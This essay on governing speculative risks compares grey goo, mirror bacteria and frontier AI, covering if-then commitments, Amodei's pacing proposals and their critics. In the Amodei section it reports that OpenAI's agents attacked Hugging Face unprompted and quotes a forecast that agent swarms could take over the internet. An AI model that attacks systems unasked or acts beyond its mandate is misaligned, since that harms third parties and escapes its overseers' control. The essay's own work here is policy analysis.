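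John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had considered technology but left out society. Their best example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until European consumers and campaigners turned against it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a technology must arrive because it is possible. It is a weaker answer to the fear of an accident, because refusing to buy a product would not stop a replicator that had already escaped. Resistance to modified food also began with people raising an alarm, so essays like Joy's are part of the social response Brown and Duguid were relying on.

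No government adopted relinquishment. In December 2003 the US Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years and, in the same law, ordered a study of responsible development that would consider self-replicating machines. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published guidelines against making artificial replicators that could copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment, a restriction that placed almost no burden on those who followed it.

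British newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, although he later wrote that he had never used the term. That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists in making them. The report discussed such machines only briefly and concentrated on nanoparticles already in production.

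Nanoparticles caused concern because of their size. A sphere's surface area per unit of volume is inversely proportional to its diameter, so grinding grains of 10 micrometres down to 10 nanometres gives the same mass a thousand times as much surface. A substance that is harmless in coarse grains may react more strongly as a very fine powder, and the particles may reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. The two academies therefore wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new substances, employers to limit workers' exposure, and an independent committee to check the particles before companies put them in cosmetics.

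They also asked for a research centre on the risks, at £5–6 million a year for ten years, but the government declined to fund one. In 2007 its Council for Science and Technology found that the government had been spending only about £600,000 a year on the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. Some rules came later. For example, cosmetics sold in the European Union have had to identify nanomaterials in their ingredient lists since 2013.

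King and colleagues thought that grey goo probably drew attention away from toxicity. The British case suggests that it can also draw attention to toxicity, because public alarm probably helped bring about the inquiry that recommended toxicity research. The inquiry could recommend this research because it was free to conclude that grey goo was the wrong danger to worry about. It is hard to blame grey goo for the long delay in funding the research, because the academies had already set grey goo aside.

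### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Existing life could not evolve into one, because every molecule would have to reverse at once, but chemists might eventually assemble one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against trying. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, estimated that the ability to do it was at least a decade away. Some of them had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that there was a major risk. They argued in four steps:

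1. A mirror bacterium could feed itself. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and these are plentiful in nature and inside animals.
2. Immune systems might fail to stop it. They recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that help to trigger a response.
3. Few natural enemies could attack it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might not be able to digest it.
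4. It could therefore spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including people.

These steps are not equally well supported. The first and the point about viruses follow fairly directly from the chemistry. The second relies on tests of single molecules, since nobody has a whole mirror bacterium to test. The fourth also depends on how well such a bacterium would compete without being able to use many natural nutrients. The group wrote only that it could not rule out the worst case. Still, the scenario is more than a mere possibility because, unlike grey goo, it has specific evidence for several of its steps.

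Adamala and colleagues suggested studying the risks of mirror bacteria without ever building one. Researchers could study how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and develop ways to detect mirror bacteria. Building one would be the obvious way to find out whether it is dangerous, but laboratory accidents happen even under strict containment. Once anyone had made a crippled version that could survive only in a laboratory, removing its safeguards would be fairly easy, and antibiotics and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk. Roden faced the same difficulty in assessing posthumans but concluded that people have an interest in making them.

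They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that funders refuse to support such work and that rules prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They proposed no new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs, or on most work with synthetic cells. The benefits they asked people to give up were small, because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

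In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research showed it would not pose severe risks. Two of the original group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They planned conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a precautionary moratorium in 2025.

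Researchers broadly agree that mirror life should not be created, but they disagree about where research should stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone opposes creating it, but reports that preventing it is proving difficult. One disputed case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's protein builder, which could make long mirror proteins for research and medicine but would also remove one of the hardest obstacles to a mirror cell. In September 2025 the biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* against halting research on them. The 2024 recommendations do not clearly settle the matter, because a ribosome is much less than a complete set of mirror proteins.

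Existing rules may not help much with synthetic cells. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) argues that oversight based on particular organisms or genetic sequences suits these cells poorly, and that regulators should consider what a system can do and where people will use it. A mirror bacterium would be an extreme example, since a list of known pathogens cannot include an organism that nobody has made.

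By November 2026 mirror life still did not exist, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, estimated that it could be created in ten to thirty years. The absence of a disaster is not evidence that the warning worked, because nobody expected mirror bacteria by now. The warning did lead some researchers to give up the goal of creating them while few of them had much to lose. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists now want to ban or heavily restrict the work. A ban will be harder to agree on if companies come to depend on techniques that stop just short of making a living mirror cell.

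### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

AI differs from both cases because the technology exists, hundreds of millions of people use it, and companies have spent vast sums on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first.

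A simple calculation shows what the dilemma depends on. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, q the probability that, if it is, the harm arrives before convincing evidence does, B the size of the harm, and c the cost of keeping a safeguard in place until the evidence arrives. If the safeguard works and officials could still adopt it in time whenever the evidence came first, acting early is worthwhile when

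p·q·B > c

Suppose p is 1 per cent, B is €100 billion and c is €200 million. Acting early then pays if q is above 20 per cent. If evidence always arrives in time, q is zero and officials should wait, however severe the danger is.

For grey goo, the chance that warning would come too late was probably low. Engineers would have had to build machines that copied themselves from supplied parts long before they could build any that gathered their own materials outdoors, and governments could have acted at that point. For mirror bacteria, evidence of feasibility should also come early, but decisive evidence of harm might come only once the organism existed. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how likely it is that warning would come too late.

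In 2024 a group of AI researchers including Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy. They wanted research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines and textbooks. They also wanted policymakers to agree in advance on which evidence would justify which response, so that people who disagreed about the present risk could still agree on a plan.

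*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that requiring a high standard of evidence before regulating can become an excuse for delay, as when tobacco companies spent decades asking for more research on whether smoking was harmful. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that waits for proof may depend on the companies with the least reason to provide it. The paper proposes 15 regulatory goals aimed largely at producing evidence, such as requiring companies to document risks and report incidents.

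The two groups disagree less about disclosure rules than about restrictions. For example, in September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down, objecting that it was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Such a law is useful whether the reports turn out alarming or reassuring. But reporting does not stop a dangerous system, and officials would still have to decide what to do if the reports were alarming.

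### If-then commitments

Some AI companies have tried to decide in advance how to respond to dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky described the method in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company commits to delaying it until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company must be able to stop users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model.

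An if-then commitment avoids what Nordmann called foreshortening, because it treats the capability as hypothetical until tests show whether it exists. A company need not predict when the capability will appear, and people who think it never will can accept the commitment because they expect it to require nothing beyond the tests. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

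The first practical difficulty was telling whether the "if" condition had been met. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring them, but its tests could no longer rule that out. This was reasonable because the safeguards barely affected ordinary users. If the same rule applied to halting development, a company could have to stop indefinitely because its tests were poor.

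Competition made it hard for companies to keep the "then" part of their if-then commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and set out separately what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do. The companies had a reasonable argument, because a pause by one of them may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But if a commitment lapses when rivals press ahead, it offers the least protection when the race is closest.

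By autumn 2026, Anthropic had said that it met one of these conditions, its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already changed his position on speed. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He compared studying the alignment of that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

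Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attack is good evidence that agents can pursue unwanted goals together. The forecast is much more speculative, because it assumes that capabilities will grow quickly and that safeguards and defences will not keep up.

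In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous models. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new and significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

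Anthropic also acted on its own. Constantin reports that it postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on better ones. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the training delay, so it was strictly a precaution.

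Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long such measures would delay dangerous AI. The table gives the median results of his group's model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
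|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He and Amodei can both be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic might lose to its rivals, while Lifland was estimating how much time the world would gain, and a large commercial sacrifice can add very little safety. However, Amodei's stated purpose was to secure and align one model, and Lifland's figures do not measure how well Anthropic uses the six weeks. The figures also depend on a model of an intelligence explosion, so they are no more reliable than its assumptions about research.

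Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and he expects the work to take many years, longer than the American lead over China. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add up to 84 days.

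Other critics object to the person making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the head of the winning company should decide how fast to go. The proposed law partly meets this objection, since government agencies could overrule Anthropic too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the law but calls Anthropic's own safety standard, which the company hopes rivals will copy, "woefully inadequate".

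### An alternative: prepare society

In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many AI executives and many of their fiercest critics mistakenly expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle in society, and therefore concentrate on how fast AI improves. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think people and organisations will largely set the pace of that change. They also reject the opposite habit of treating existing institutions as fixed and making technology fit around them.

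Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. Amodei has written that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe, for instance by replacing some tests with simulations.

Narayanan and Kapoor were earlier more sceptical about drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, and argued that policies designed to control superintelligence could do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Their new essay accepts that slowing change can gain valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding and repairing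 damage. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence.

Kapoor and colleagues differ from Amodei most clearly over the evidence on self-improvement, which Amodei thinks has begun. They accept that AI has advanced rapidly on research tasks whose results are easy to check, but when they gave AI agents open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. These findings are compatible, since AI that writes and tests code can make a company's engineers much faster even if it cannot choose a good research question. An intelligence explosion depends on whether open-ended research remains a bottleneck, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve. If agents start producing papers that reviewers accept, the case for Amodei's speed limit will be considerably stronger.

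The argument from bottlenecks applies better to AI's benefits than to some of its dangers. A new drug needs trials and a regulator's approval, but agents can break into a computer network without anyone's permission. Attackers face bottlenecks too, and defenders can also use AI. Anthropic, for instance, says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. But defenders have to repair their systems before an attack, and many hospitals and local governments are slow to do so. This is a reason for resilience and for slowing the models that attackers might use.

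The two proposals are more compatible than the rhetoric around them suggests. Extra time is of little use unless someone uses it to strengthen defences, and strengthening defences takes time. The proposals compete mainly for political effort, because a legislature that spends a session debating limits on the speed of development may not get round to securing hospital computers.

### When the scenario never occurs

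Suppose that each feared scenario turns out to be imaginary. The measures people have proposed would then have very different costs.

| Measure | Cost if the scenario never occurs | How easily people can reverse it | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity tests for nanoparticles | Tests and later sales | Easily | Protects workers and consumers now |
| Ban on making mirror bacteria | Some basic science | Easily while nobody has built one | Few |
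| Securing AI models against theft | Staff and slower work | Easily | Stops ordinary thieves and spies |
| 60–90-day wait before using a model in AI research | Slower progress in AI | Each wait ends by itself, though the law may not | Time to find ordinary faults |
| International pause in AI research | Delayed medicine and science | Legally easy, but rivals may have gained ground | Time for society to adapt |

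A measure with other benefits can be justified even if the scenario it guards against is unlikely. This is why resilience appeals to people who doubt the more extreme scenarios, and why nanoparticle testing did not depend on whether people believed in grey goo. The ban on mirror bacteria has few other benefits but is still easy to defend, because it requires little sacrifice and might prevent irreversible harm. An international pause would require much more sacrifice and would help most if the danger were real, so its advocates need the strongest evidence about both the danger and the chance that rivals would comply.

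Even the milder measures can be hard to reverse fully. A 90-day waiting period expires on its own, but an agency created to enforce it may outlive the reason for it. Delay can also be irreversible. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and warning of a danger comes one year ahead, governments that wait for the warning cannot finish the treaty in time.

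Governments could prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools might include ways for one country to check how much computing power another is using to train AI. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen can support building them, because doing so means giving up little compared with a pause. The main risk is that a government will use them for something else, such as monitoring companies or countries that pose no danger.
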